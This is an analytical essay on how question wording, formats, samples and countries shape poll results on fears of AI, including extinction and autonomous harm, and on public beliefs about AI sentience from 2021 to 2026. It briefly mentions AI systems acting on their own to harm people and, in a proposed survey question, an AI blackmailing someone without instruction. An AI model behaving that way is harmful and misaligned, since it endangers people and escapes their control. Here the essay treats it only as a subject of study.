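The total of 105.1% therefore means that *a* is about 5 percentage points larger than *b*. At least 5% of respondents agreed with both statements, and the share is higher if some people rejected both. (This is approximate, because the researchers leave out people with no opinion, who may differ between the two statements.)

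A person can agree with both statements without contradiction if they think people will keep control of AI and some of them will use it to kill everyone else. A person can also sincerely reject both, since AI could escape control without exterminating anyone. The answers to this pair are therefore consistent with acquiescence, but they can't measure it.

In other answers from the supplement, 72.4% agreed that AI safety is one of the most important issues in the world today, but only 29.8% agreed with a similar statement about the welfare of AIs. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, can't produce a gap of more than 40 points between two statements in the same format.

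In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. A person can consistently agree with both. Two other statements were closer to opposites: 45.4% agreed that AI would make life better for the average person, and 34.9% agreed that it would make life worse. These add up to about 80%, so more people agreed with neither statement than with both.

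People can also agree with a statement because it contains little to dispute. In 2023, according to the research organisation GovAI, 91% of Americans agreed that AI "is a technology that requires careful management". People can agree with that whether they fear human extinction or only want fewer scam calls.

Survey researchers can reduce acquiescence by asking "how likely is it?" and offering answers from very likely to very unlikely, so that people have no statement to agree with. The format may not matter much for questions about extinction. In AIMS, 47.9% agreed with the extinction statement, close to the 44% who had told YouGov a few months earlier that extinction was likely. Part of the difference comes from leaving out people with no opinion.

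### Naming AI or describing it

In early 2026 YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI. YouGov reported in March that 41% were very or somewhat concerned. A month later, 45% said the same about AI.

The broader question should have the higher figure, because anyone who fears that AI will end humanity also fears that a technology will. Its figure was instead 4 points lower, which could be due to chance, since the margin of error on the difference is nearly 5 points. But nuclear weapons are a technology too, and 66% were concerned about them in April 2023, when YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction one by one. Even allowing for the three years between the polls, 41% is far too low if respondents had nuclear weapons in mind. Many probably thought of phones and computers, especially as the survey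 also asked about smartphones, social media and attention spans.

People seem to react to the example a question brings to mind rather than to everything the question covers. A poll about "technology" is therefore a poor substitute for one about AI, and a trend shouldn't combine the two.

How a pollster describes AI may affect answers more than the name the pollster uses for it. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", and 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, 48% of respondents to a Rethink Priorities poll expected more good than harm. Rethink Priorities suggested that Monmouth's phrase makes people imagine a hostile machine with a will of its own, which fits the experiments in which readers felt more threatened by an autonomous assistant. But the two polls also used different samples, and Rethink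 Priorities offered more answers on each side of neutral. The extra answers may have drawn people away from the middle option, equal good and harm, which 46% chose in Monmouth's poll and 19% chose in Rethink Priorities' poll.

### Lists and forced choices

Respondents who rate each danger separately can say they are concerned about all of them, but when they can pick only a limited number from a list, they have to choose among them. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an August survey in which 1,128 adult citizens picked "up to three" of the most likely causes of human extinction. The table compares their choices with YouGov's separate ratings from April 2023 and with Rethink Priorities' question from the same month, which allowed only one choice.

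| Cause of extinction | Concerned, each rated separately (2023) | Among up to three most likely (2025) | Single most likely (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% | 42% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% | 8% |
| AI | 46% | 16% | 4% |

The figure for AI falls from 46% to 16% to 4%, although public opinion on AI did not collapse, and AI ranked fifth in both YouGov surveys. The separate ratings measured concern while the lists measured likelihood, but the limit on choices alone would lower most figures. YouGov's respondents in 2025 made an average of about 2.1 choices, so the percentages for all the causes could total only about 208%. In the single-choice question, the total can't exceed 100%.

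When people choose from a list of dangers, a low share for AI means that they think other dangers are more likely, but they may still think AI is dangerous. Lists can also mislead when used to measure change. If a war breaks out and more people choose nuclear war, the share choosing AI can fall even though nobody has become less afraid of it.

A forced choice between two worries has the same weakness, because it shows which worry is stronger but not how strong either one is. In September 2026, 52% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% that they were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The two results are compatible because the 33% leaves out anyone who is seriously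 worried about autonomous AI but even more worried about criminals and governments using AI.

Adding a middle option to a forced choice also changes the answers. When Politico asked whether AI is good enough and companies should pause development to reduce the risks, or whether they should continue because of the benefits, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Many people in Politico's poll who wanted development to slow down may have chosen the pause as the nearest answer.

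### Arguments inside the question

Almost all the comparisons so far are between separate polls, which differ in date, sample and surrounding questions as well as wording. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster has to split one sample at random and give each group a different version of the question. Both kinds of comparison exist for questions about support for a pause in AI development.

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the pause letter, quoted the letter's warning, and then asked whether they supported a six-month pause. The question included no argument against a pause. Critics objected, so in its second poll that month YouGov split respondents into three groups. One read no argument, one read the argument in favour, and one read arguments on both sides. Rethink Priorities also wrote a balanced version, which said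 that "some" technology leaders wanted a pause and others opposed it.

| Poll in 2023 | What respondents read first | Support for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Argument in favour | 69% |
| YouGov, second April poll | No argument | 58% |
| YouGov, second April poll | Argument in favour | 61% |
| YouGov, second April poll | Arguments on both sides | 60% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Arguments on both sides | 51% |
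| AIMS supplement, May–July | Argument in favour, as in YouGov's first poll | 69.1% |
| AIMS supplement, May–July | The critics' view | 65.9% |

In YouGov's second poll, support differed by at most 3 points between the three versions of the question. With about 330 people in each group, only a difference of about 7 points or more would stand out from chance, so the argument had no detectable effect, though it could have had a small one. Even among respondents who read the argument in favour, support was 8 points lower than in the first poll. Something else, such as the sample, the earlier questions or chance, made more difference than the argument.

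Rethink Priorities' suggestion that balanced wording explains the 51% support in its poll is doubtful, because YouGov's balanced version still found 60%. The answer options may be a better explanation. Rethink Priorities let people stay neutral, and 20% did. Among those who took a side, support was 67% in its poll and 74% in YouGov's balanced version, which narrows the gap from 9 points to 7.

Anthis and colleagues repeated YouGov's original question and then presented the issue from the critics' side. Support fell only from 69.1% to 65.9%, a difference that could arise by chance between two random samples of that size. If the same respondents answered both versions, they may also have wanted to appear consistent, which would make the effect of the framing look smaller than it is. Even so, most respondents still expressed support after seeing the critics' case, so one-sided wording is unlikely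 to explain the majority.

Two other tests, each within a single survey, also found little effect. GovAI reports that in 2018, agreement with the statement about careful management did not differ significantly between respondents who read about AI, robots or both. Clearer Thinking's longer descriptions of each danger had no clear effect on concern either. All these tests changed the background information or the label, but not the judgement respondents had to make. None of them compared "could" with "will", or questions about concern with questions about likelihood, which are the changes that coincide with the largest gaps between polls.

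### Questions earlier in the survey

The other questions in a survey can also change the answers, which is called a *context effect*. Someone who has just answered ten questions about dangerous AI may find a ban more sensible than someone who has just answered ten about smartphones. Fox News (2026) notes with its polls that question wording and order can both influence results.

The AIMS surveys of 2023 contain a possible example. In the main survey, 61.5% of respondents supported a global ban on developing sentience in AI. In the supplement, which concentrated more on risks to humans, 69.5% supported the same ban. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the margin on the difference is only about 4 points. Support for two other bans was also higher in the supplement:

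| Proposed ban | Main survey, April–May 2023 | Supplement, May–July 2023 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development of sentience in AI | 61.5% | 69.5% | 8.0 points |
| AI-enhanced humans | 65.8% | 71.1% | 5.3 points |
| Robot-human hybrids | 67.8% | 72.3% | 4.5 points |

Anthis and colleagues mention the difference in questions, the later dates of the supplement and random variation as possible explanations. The later dates are a serious possibility because the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, published in May, was in the news while people were answering. But in the main survey, support for the ban on sentience had risen by only 3.8 points between late 2021 and spring 2023, a period that included Lemoine's claim, ChatGPT and the pause letter. A further rise of 8 points within a few weeks would be remarkably fast, which makes a context effect more plausible. To settle the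 matter, the researchers would have had to ask a random half of the supplement's respondents about the bans before asking them about risk.

Whichever explanation is right, the supplement's figure should not be used to measure the trend. Comparing 57.7% in the 2021 main survey with 69.5% in the supplement would give a rise of almost 12 points, three times the rise between the two main surveys.

Evidence is mixed on whether the surrounding questions affect answers to the extinction question. YouGov (2023) first asked it after two other questions about AI and found 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in total. In a second poll, with different questions before it, the figures were 18% and 28%, which suggests that the original order had made little difference. But when Anthis and colleagues asked the same question in their supplement, 51.5% were concerned. The extra 5.5 points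 could come from the supplement's focus on risk, its later dates or a different pool of volunteers.

### Rewriting a poor question

One question in Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) has several of these faults. The advocacy group asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" within "the next few years", and gave as examples developing biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons and blackmailing users. Of the 2,000 adults, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure.

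A respondent who thinks such misuse has a 1% chance can say yes to "could", and so can one who is certain of it, and the yes-or-no format does not record the difference. The question gives weapons and blackmail as examples, so a respondent thinking of either one, or of something else such as fake videos, can also say yes. "Used" suggests that a person is in charge, but "blackmailing users" suggests an AI acting alone, so the question does not separate the two as Quinnipiac's forced choice did. "The next few years" could mean two years or ten. The question also does not measure worry.

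A better version would cover one danger at a time, with a deadline and a clear culprit:

1. "How likely or unlikely is it that, in the next five years, someone will use AI to help make a biological weapon?"
2. "How likely or unlikely is it that, in the next five years, an AI system will blackmail someone without any person telling it to?"
3. "In the past month, how often, if at all, have you worried about an AI system acting without anyone telling it to?"

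The answer choices for the first two questions would be "very likely," "somewhat likely," "somewhat unlikely," "very unlikely" and "not sure." The choices for the third would range from "every day" to "never." Comparing the answers to the second and third questions would show how many people expect AI to act on its own and how many of those people worry about it.

The pollster should ask the first two questions in random order and reverse the order of the answers for half the sample, since some people tend to pick the first answer listed. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults on other subjects, did both. A small group should also try out the questions beforehand and explain how they understood them. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, reviewed 44 papers with public surveys on AI and found that 38 had no feedback from participants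 at the design stage.

The new questions would probably produce less alarming figures than 63%, but comparing them with the old figure would not show whether people had become calmer. To continue the trend, the pollster would have to run both versions once, each with a random half of the sample. With 1,000 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference would be a little over 4 points, small enough to show roughly how much of the drop came from the wording.

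## How the choice of respondents changes the answer

Two surveys with identical questions can give different results if different kinds of people answer them. Pauketat and colleagues measured the size of this effect on attitudes to AI in late 2024 by giving the AIMS questionnaire to 1,099 US adults recruited by Ipsos and to 1,510 from Prolific, the website that also supplied the participants for the Corion experiments.

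Ipsos used the same six census quotas as in 2021, which include education and income. On Prolific, the researchers chose the "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for fewer traits, including age, sex and ethnicity. Before comparing answers to individual items, they weighted the Ipsos sample on all six traits and the Prolific sample on those three.

### One questionnaire, two samples

The samples differed significantly on 82% of the items. Two random samples of the same population would differ on only about 5%. With this many respondents, a gap of about 4 percentage points is enough to be significant, so some of the differences may be small. Several answers about sentient AI differed by more than that (the figures on beliefs and experience are unweighted):

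| Answer, November–December 2024 | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Sentient AI does not exist yet | 45% | 64% |
| Not sure whether it exists | 38% | 25% |
| Sentient AI is possible | 35% | 41% |
| Support for a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |

Prolific respondents were less likely to think that sentient AI exists but more likely to think it possible, so researchers can't correct Prolific results by adding a fixed number of points to every answer.

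The gap is also large enough to create a false trend. If the Sentience Institute had moved its survey from Ipsos to Prolific between two waves, support for the ban would have appeared to fall by 9 points even if no one had changed their mind. The actual change between the main surveys of 2021 and 2023 was less than half as large.

Familiarity with AI could explain the gap. Only 16% of the Prolific sample reported no experience with AI, compared with 48% of the Ipsos sample. Prolific respondents were also more liberal and less religious, and 51% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 39% of Ipsos respondents. If these traits caused the gap, weighting the Prolific sample on them would remove it.

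### Why weighting would not close the gap

Pauketat and colleagues tested this with an *Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition*, a method that splits the gap between two group averages into a part that measured traits account for and a remainder:

Ipsos average − Prolific average = Σ *b*ₖ(*x*ₖ,Ipsos − *x*ₖ,Prolific) + remainder

Here *x*ₖ is the average of trait *k* in each sample, and *b*ₖ is how much the score changes with that trait, averaged over the two samples. The remainder covers unmeasured traits and traits that affect attitudes differently in the two samples. Weighting makes the samples' traits equal, so it can remove only the first part.

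Average perceived threat was 4.72 in the Ipsos sample and 4.47 in the Prolific sample, a gap of 0.25 points. The table gives the published percentages in points, with the contribution of "other measured traits" calculated by subtraction.

| Source of the gap in perceived threat | Share of gap | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to AI in stories, news and other media | 39.4% | +0.10 |
| Politics | 4.6% | +0.01 |
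| Sex | 0.4% | 0.00 |
| Age | −4.8% | −0.01 |
| Income | −12.1% | −0.03 |
| Experiences with AIs | −60.0% | −0.15 |
| Other measured traits | −7.6% | −0.02 |
| **All measured traits** | **−40.1%** | **−0.10** |
| **Remainder** | **140.1%** | **+0.35** |

Prolific respondents scored 0.25 points below Ipsos respondents on how threatened they felt. They also read and watched more about AI, and people who did so tended to feel less threatened, which accounts for 0.10 points of the gap. But Prolific respondents also had more experiences with AIs, such as conversations, and people with more of these experiences tended to feel more threatened. Based on all their measured traits, Prolific respondents would be expected to score 0.10 points above Ipsos respondents, so making the samples match on these traits would widen the gap to 0.35 points.

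The researchers also decomposed the gaps in five other attitudes, and the measured traits never explained more than 8% of any gap. They conclude that it would be hard to approximate the Ipsos results by adjusting Prolific data for demographics.

One unmeasured factor could be that people who like technology are more willing to join an online panel. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) offers a related example from a proposed panel of human and AI respondents. People who said they were likely to join had a more positive attitude to AI than those who said they were unlikely to (3.63 against 3.13 on the study's scale). The two groups did not differ in education, so weighting by education would not have corrected the difference in attitude. But these were stated intentions, and a panel with AI members may appeal especially to people who like AI.

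Two earlier studies also suggest that education is not the main cause. The Prolific sample in *Chain of Alignment* (2024) matched US adults fairly well on age, gender and political party but was slightly better educated. It was more optimistic about AI than respondents to a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The balanced samples in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) included too few college-educated people but were still more excited and less concerned about AI than Pew's respondents.

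Rethink Priorities recruited from Prolific in April 2023, which may partly explain why it found less worry than YouGov did. The choice of respondents matters less in the Corion experiments because the researchers compared randomly assigned groups from the same pool. Even so, an effect may be larger or smaller among Prolific users than among the public.

The Ipsos sample also has weaknesses. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) calls the AIMS data nationally representative, but the respondents come from commercial panels, including Ipsos's iSay and panels run by Dynata and Disqo. The two samples disagree, but comparing them can't prove which is closer to the truth.

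Careless answers, for instance, could have inflated the 17% who said that sentient AI exists, because someone who clicks at random will choose "yes" about a third of the time. If the true figure were 11%, about 27% of the Ipsos respondents would have had to click at random to raise it to 17%. That seems too many for carelessness to explain the whole gap, though it could explain some. Asking the AIMS questions to a panel built from a random sample, such as the Annenberg Public Policy Center's, would be a better check.

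### The same fears outside the United States

Pollsters have asked about these fears much less often in other countries. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* database has 1,785 poll questions from 50 countries, but its group of questions on concern about extinction covers only one country, and its group on perceived extinction risk covers only two. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?* focuses on North America and Europe and warns against applying its findings elsewhere.

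The best comparison on extinction comes from Politico's September 2026 poll, which also covered Britain, Germany, France, Spain and Canada. Depending on the country, 55% to 65% of respondents rated the risk that AI will destroy humanity as moderate or higher, according to Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*, a Russian-language news report on the poll. The American figure of 63% is near the top. Among Americans, 17% called the outcome almost certain, compared with an average of 12% across the six countries.

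A different question produced far lower figures in much the same region. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that in August 2025, only 9% to 16% of respondents in each of nine countries put robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. The American figure that month was 16%, which no other country exceeded. Countries differed by at most 10 points within each poll, while the results of the two polls differed by about 40 points or more. In these Western countries, the wording and format of the question matter much more than the respondents' nationality.

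General attitudes to AI vary more. In the same YouGov survey, 31% to 36% of people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States expected AI's drawbacks to outweigh its benefits, compared with 14% to 27% in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Worry is growing in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 41% of a representative sample of 2,000 people in Britain said they were afraid of AI. That figure doesn't distinguish between fear of extinction, unemployment and other things.

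International evidence on AI consciousness is weaker. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, runs online discussions called Global Dialogues with people from more than 70 countries. It reports that 36.3% of participants had felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". This question combines two different experiences, since a chatbot can seem to understand a person's mood without seeming conscious. It also measures a past impression rather than a belief or a fear, and people may have soon dismissed that impression.

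Agnew, CIP's research director, reports dramatic cultural differences among 1,023 respondents. If they were spread evenly over 70 countries, each country would have about 15 respondents and a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points. A sample this size might support comparisons between continents, but not between countries.

The available surveys of Asia, Africa and Latin America mostly measure general worry. For *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. They asked which feelings or emotions the phrase "Artificial Intelligence" brought to mind and sorted the answers into groups, placing some in more than one.

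| Country, 2019 | Worrying | Exciting |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 33% | 14% |
| Australia | 31% | 17% |
| France | 31% | 10% |
| United States | 30% | 15% |
| Brazil | 21% | 23% |
| South Korea | 14% | 6% |
| Nigeria | 11% | 25% |
| India | 9% | 36% |

Some people mentioned loss of control, including one Brazilian who feared that an AI might become "too autonomous and turn against us". But the "worrying" group also includes fears about privacy and jobs, so the table doesn't show how common the fear of losing control was in each country. The table also predates ChatGPT by more than three years.

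### How far countries can be ranked

Ranking countries requires questions that mean the same thing in every language. Kelley and colleagues had specialists remove terms that would be hard to translate, then gave translators instructions for each question and standard wording for the answer scales. They still list poor translation as a possible source of error.

Questions about sentience would be harder to translate than questions about feelings. Even in English, scholars use "conscious" and "sentient" inconsistently (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, 2024). In French, *conscience* means both consciousness and moral conscience, so a French respondent might think a question about conscious AI is about whether a machine can tell right from wrong. Translators could add a definition like the one in AIMS, but they would still have to check how respondents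 understood it.

A survey's language also determines who can take part. Kelley and colleagues offered theirs only in English in Nigeria, and in English and Hindi in India. Online panels in poorer countries tend to overrepresent city dwellers, and the Indian respondents were 70% male with an average age of 30. Indian panel members are known for giving answers they think will please, so the researchers advise caution about the optimism they found in India.

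Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) avoided some of these problems by using nationally representative samples in 25 countries. But interviewers phoned people in some countries, such as Japan, Britain and South Korea, and visited them in others, such as India, Brazil and Indonesia. People may be more or less willing to admit a fear by phone than in person, and the survey can't separate this effect from real differences between countries.

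Many people also know little about AI. Pew Research Center found that around half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about it, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Low worry in a country may therefore mean that people feel safe or that they have not yet thought about AI. Many Europeans have not taken a side either. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, Poland, France, Italy and Hungary were neutral or undecided about the merits of AI.

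People in different countries may also use agree-or-disagree scales differently. In Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), part of the annual AI Index, Japan consistently had some of the lowest rates of agreement with eight statements about AI, including ones on excitement and nervousness. Japanese respondents may hold fewer strong views on AI, or they may be reluctant to agree with statements of any kind. Rankings can also change quickly. In India, the share of people nervous about AI rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country in the survey.

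Even the overall mood depends on the question. On 17 September 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported pessimism about jobs and inequality in a Pew survey of 37 countries. Five days later, Gallup published its own survey of 37 countries, and *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern. In 34 of Gallup's countries, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Both results can be right, since a person can like AI and still expect it to destroy jobs.

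Some broad differences between countries recur despite these problems. Gallup found high worry in Western countries in 2026, as Kelley and colleagues had in 2019. South Koreans worried relatively little both in the 2019 online survey and in Pew's phone interviews in 2025, when only 16% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. South Korea is a rich country with wide exposure to technology, so low worry is not limited to places where few people have heard of AI. This evidence does not support ranking countries by fear of sentient AI.

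### A self-selected sample in Saudi Arabia

Commercial panels at least control whom they invite and how many people of each kind take part. Researchers who post a questionnaire on social media give up most of that control and get a *convenience sample* of whoever is easy to reach and willing to answer. For *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) collected 300 responses this way in Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2023. They reported that 96% of participants feared death and 92.7% felt anxious about meaninglessness in connection with AI, and warned of a potential "psychological pandemic".

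The form was in English, which excluded Saudis who don't read English. About three-quarters of the participants were 30 or younger, and just over half came from health, science or engineering. Nobody knows how many people saw the form and ignored it. People who were already anxious about AI may have been more likely to fill it in.

The questionnaire was also a problem, because many participants probably ignored its mention of AI and described their anxiety about life in general. The researchers took 13 general yes-or-no statements about existential anxiety, such as often thinking about death, and put "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each one. Of the 300 participants, 143 said they were unaware of recent AI such as ChatGPT, yet their average anxiety score was 8.62 out of 13, almost the same as the 8.65 among people who had tried ChatGPT.

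The 96% also depends on how the researchers counted. Two statements concerned death, and the published totals imply that an anxious answer to either one counted as fear. On the first statement, 90.3% of respondents gave an anxious answer, and on the second, 61.7% did. If the two answers were unrelated, the share with at least one anxious answer would be 1 − 0.097 × 0.383, or 96.3%, almost exactly the published figure. The answers therefore appear to be unrelated, although both statements should measure the same fear.

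Alkhalifah and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and the results may not apply elsewhere. A larger sample would not have solved the main problems, because 30,000 volunteers can be as unrepresentative as 300. To estimate how many Saudis fear AI, researchers would need to draw a random sample of the population, interview people in Arabic as well as English, and ask directly about AI.

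## Whether people think AI is or will be sentient, from 2021 to now

The AIMS survey is the longest record of what Americans believe about sentient AI. Its researchers recruit respondents for each main wave in much the same way, ask them the same questions and give them the same definition, which avoids most of the problems of comparing different pollsters' results. The Sentience Institute published the newest results on 7 December 2026 in *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare*. The share of Americans who think some existing AI is sentient has hardly changed in five years, while support for banning the development of sentient AI has grown.

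| AIMS main survey | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some existing AI is sentient | 18% | 18.8% | 17% | 17% |
| Support for a ban on developing sentient AI | 57.7% | 61.5% | 66% | 69% |

The table has no column for the 2025 wave because the Institute's announcement mainly compares 2026 with 2021.

### Belief that AI is already sentient

More than 80% of Americans do not think any existing AI is sentient, but that includes many who are not sure, and fewer than half rule it out. In 2023, 42.2% said that no existing AI was sentient and 39.0% were not sure. In 2024, Pauketat and colleagues found 45% and 38%.

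The margin of error on the difference between two waves is about 3.4 points for this question, so belief may have risen or fallen by two or three points undetected. An increase from 18% to 25% would have been large enough to detect.

Respondents also rate how far existing AIs have particular mental capacities, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating for having feelings rose from 33.7 in 2021 to 36.5 in 2023. Overall mind perception also rose, and Pauketat and colleagues found the clearest increase in the belief that AIs can think analytically. By 2026, the ratings for feelings and emotions had fallen back to their 2021 levels, and people felt less socially connected to AI than before. One respondent described AI tools as "non-living tools that don't have the capacity to experience feelings".

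This reversal is surprising given the findings of Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*. They asked 300 US residents about ChatGPT and found that more frequent users of such tools attributed more consciousness to it. If using a chatbot made people see a mind in it, the national average should have risen as millions more people started using chatbots. Perhaps people who already sense a mind in ChatGPT enjoy talking to it more, and so use it more often. Or the impression may be strong at first and fade with familiarity.

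A third possibility is that the chatbots changed. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) describes research in which phrases such as "I might be wrong", an emotional tone and autobiographical remarks led people to attribute more experience to an AI. A company could therefore shift the ratings by changing how its chatbot talks, even if nobody's general view of machines changed. The AIMS averages can't separate these explanations.

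### Why one study finds 5% and another two-thirds

Colombatto and Fleming also reported a far higher figure than AIMS, with 67% of their participants attributing at least some possibility of conscious experience to ChatGPT. The University of Waterloo announced the study under a headline to the effect that most people say AI is conscious, and Live Science ran a similarly strong headline, *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*.

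The 67% includes everyone who placed ChatGPT above the bottom of a graded scale, so it is not the share who believe ChatGPT is conscious. It would include a person who considers a conscious chatbot very unlikely but not impossible. In the AIMS survey, where the options are "yes", "no" and "not sure", the same person would be unlikely to choose "yes". The 67% is much closer to the 57.8% of AIMS respondents who answered "yes" or "not sure" in 2023 than to the 18.8% who answered "yes".

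*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a more detailed survey, in which 825 US adults from Prolific and 582 AI researchers gave probabilities in May 2024. It defines *subjective experience* as having a point of view of one's own, from which one perceives things and feels pleasure or pain, so the term covers both consciousness and sentience.

Of the adults, 368 estimated the chance that an AI system with subjective experience already existed. At least a quarter of them put it at zero, the median was 5%, and at least three-quarters gave 25% or less. Researchers could use these same answers to report that at least half the public thinks AI may be conscious, if they count everyone who gave a chance of 5% or more. If they count only people who think it more likely than not, the share is at most a quarter.

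The average of these estimates was 16%. This is an average probability, not the share of people who think AI is conscious, and its closeness to the AIMS figure of 17% is a coincidence. The average could be 16% because everyone sees a 16% chance, or because 16% of people are certain that AI is conscious and the rest are certain that it isn't.

Ratings on a graded scale are also ambiguous unless the question defines the numbers. Dreksler and colleagues asked for a probability, but respondents to the AIMS item rate how far AIs have feelings. A rating of 36 might mean that the respondent thinks AIs have faint feelings, thinks there is roughly a one-in-three chance that they have real ones, or has no idea and is staying near the middle. This ambiguity may be why the average rating for feelings looks high compared with the small share of people who call any AI sentient.

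At the other extreme, only 5% of the 2,003 UK adults surveyed by the research company Public First in March 2023 said that the most advanced AI could feel pain (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023, *What does the public think about AI?*). Fernandez and colleagues later cited this as the share who believe that some AI is already sentient, alongside 19% from AIMS. But pain is only one of the experiences a sentient being might have, and perhaps the one people are least willing to attribute to a machine. Fernandez and colleagues also mention a 2010 study by Sytsma and Machery in which ordinary people were more willing than philosophers to accept that a robot could see red, but rejected the idea that it felt pain.

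Most of Dupont and colleagues' respondents thought that animals could feel pain, with 97% saying so of dogs or cats, 70% of goldfish and 64% of ants. When asked which animal came closest to the most advanced AI in intelligence, 27% chose a human adult and 10% chose a dog. Many people evidently regard AI as intelligent but unable to feel pain. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) also treats attributions of experience and of intelligence as distinct.

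| Study | What respondents judged | Answers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupont and colleagues, UK, 2023 | Whether the most advanced AI can feel pain | Yes | 5% |
| AIMS, US, 2023 | Whether any existing AI is sentient | Yes | 18.8% |
| AIMS, US, 2023 | Whether any existing AI is sentient | Yes or not sure | 57.8% |
| Colombatto and Fleming, US | How far ChatGPT has conscious experience | Anything above the lowest rating | 67% |

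### Whether and when sentient AI will arrive

More people think AI could become sentient than think it already is. In the 2024 AIMS wave, 35% said sentient AI was possible, 25% said it was impossible and 40% were not sure. A 2023 poll by the news site The Verge, which Fernandez and colleagues cite, found that around half of more than 2,000 American adults expected a sentient AI to emerge at some point.

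These results seem to conflict, since anyone who expects something to happen must also think it possible. The large "not sure" group in AIMS probably explains much of the difference. Among AIMS respondents who took a position, 58% thought sentient AI was possible.

AIMS respondents also estimate how many years it will take for AI to become sentient. The median estimate fell from 10 years in 2021 to 5 years in 2023. Pauketat and colleagues did not find the drop statistically significant in their 2023 report, although a later paper from the same group describes the public's timelines as shortening. The comparison between the two years may also be unreliable.

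Respondents who thought that sentient AI already existed, or never would, had to type a code instead of a number of years. In 2021, they typed "0" for never and "-1" for already. In 2023, the researchers swapped the two codes. The new codes are more natural, since something zero years away is already here, but the swap means that mistakes would have affected the two waves differently.

Misread answers of 0 could have made the fall in the median between the 2021 and 2023 waves look larger than it was. In 2021, the researchers read a 0 as "never" and left it out of the median, because a person who expects no sentient AI has no date to give. But some respondents may have meant that AI was already sentient. If five people typed 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and the first meant that, the true median would be 10 years, but leaving out the 0 would raise it to 15. In 2023, a 0 counted as a belief that sentient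 AI was already here, so anyone who typed it to mean "no chance" would have pulled the median down. Nobody knows how many answers were misread in either wave.

On a different question, which did not use the codes, respondents' estimates of how likely AI is to become sentient within 100 years rose significantly between 2021 and 2023. So people did come to see sentient AI as more likely, even though they did not really halve the time they expected it to take.

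The median of five years excludes everyone who answered "never" and counts everyone who thinks AI is already sentient as a forecast of zero years, so it doesn't mean that half of Americans expected sentient AI by 2028.

Dreksler and colleagues obtained much later dates. They randomly split respondents into two groups. One group estimated the probability that an AI with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. The other group was given probabilities and named the year by which such an AI would exist with each probability. Everyone separately estimated the chance that no AI would ever have subjective experience. The table gives the median answers.

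| Question, May 2024 | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it exists in 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| Chance that it exists by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Chance that it exists by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Year by which the chance is 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year by which the chance is 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year by which the chance is 90% | 2075 | 2100 |
| Chance that it never exists | 25% | 10% |

AI researchers and the public gave similar forecasts of when AI will have subjective experience. When Dreksler and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, the dates at which the two groups reached 50% did not differ significantly. The clearest disagreement was that the public thought it more likely that AI would never have subjective experience. However, only 6.2% of the researchers who received the invitation took part. The email did not reveal that the survey was about subjective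 experience, so interest in the subject is unlikely to explain who replied, but those who did may still be unusual in other ways.

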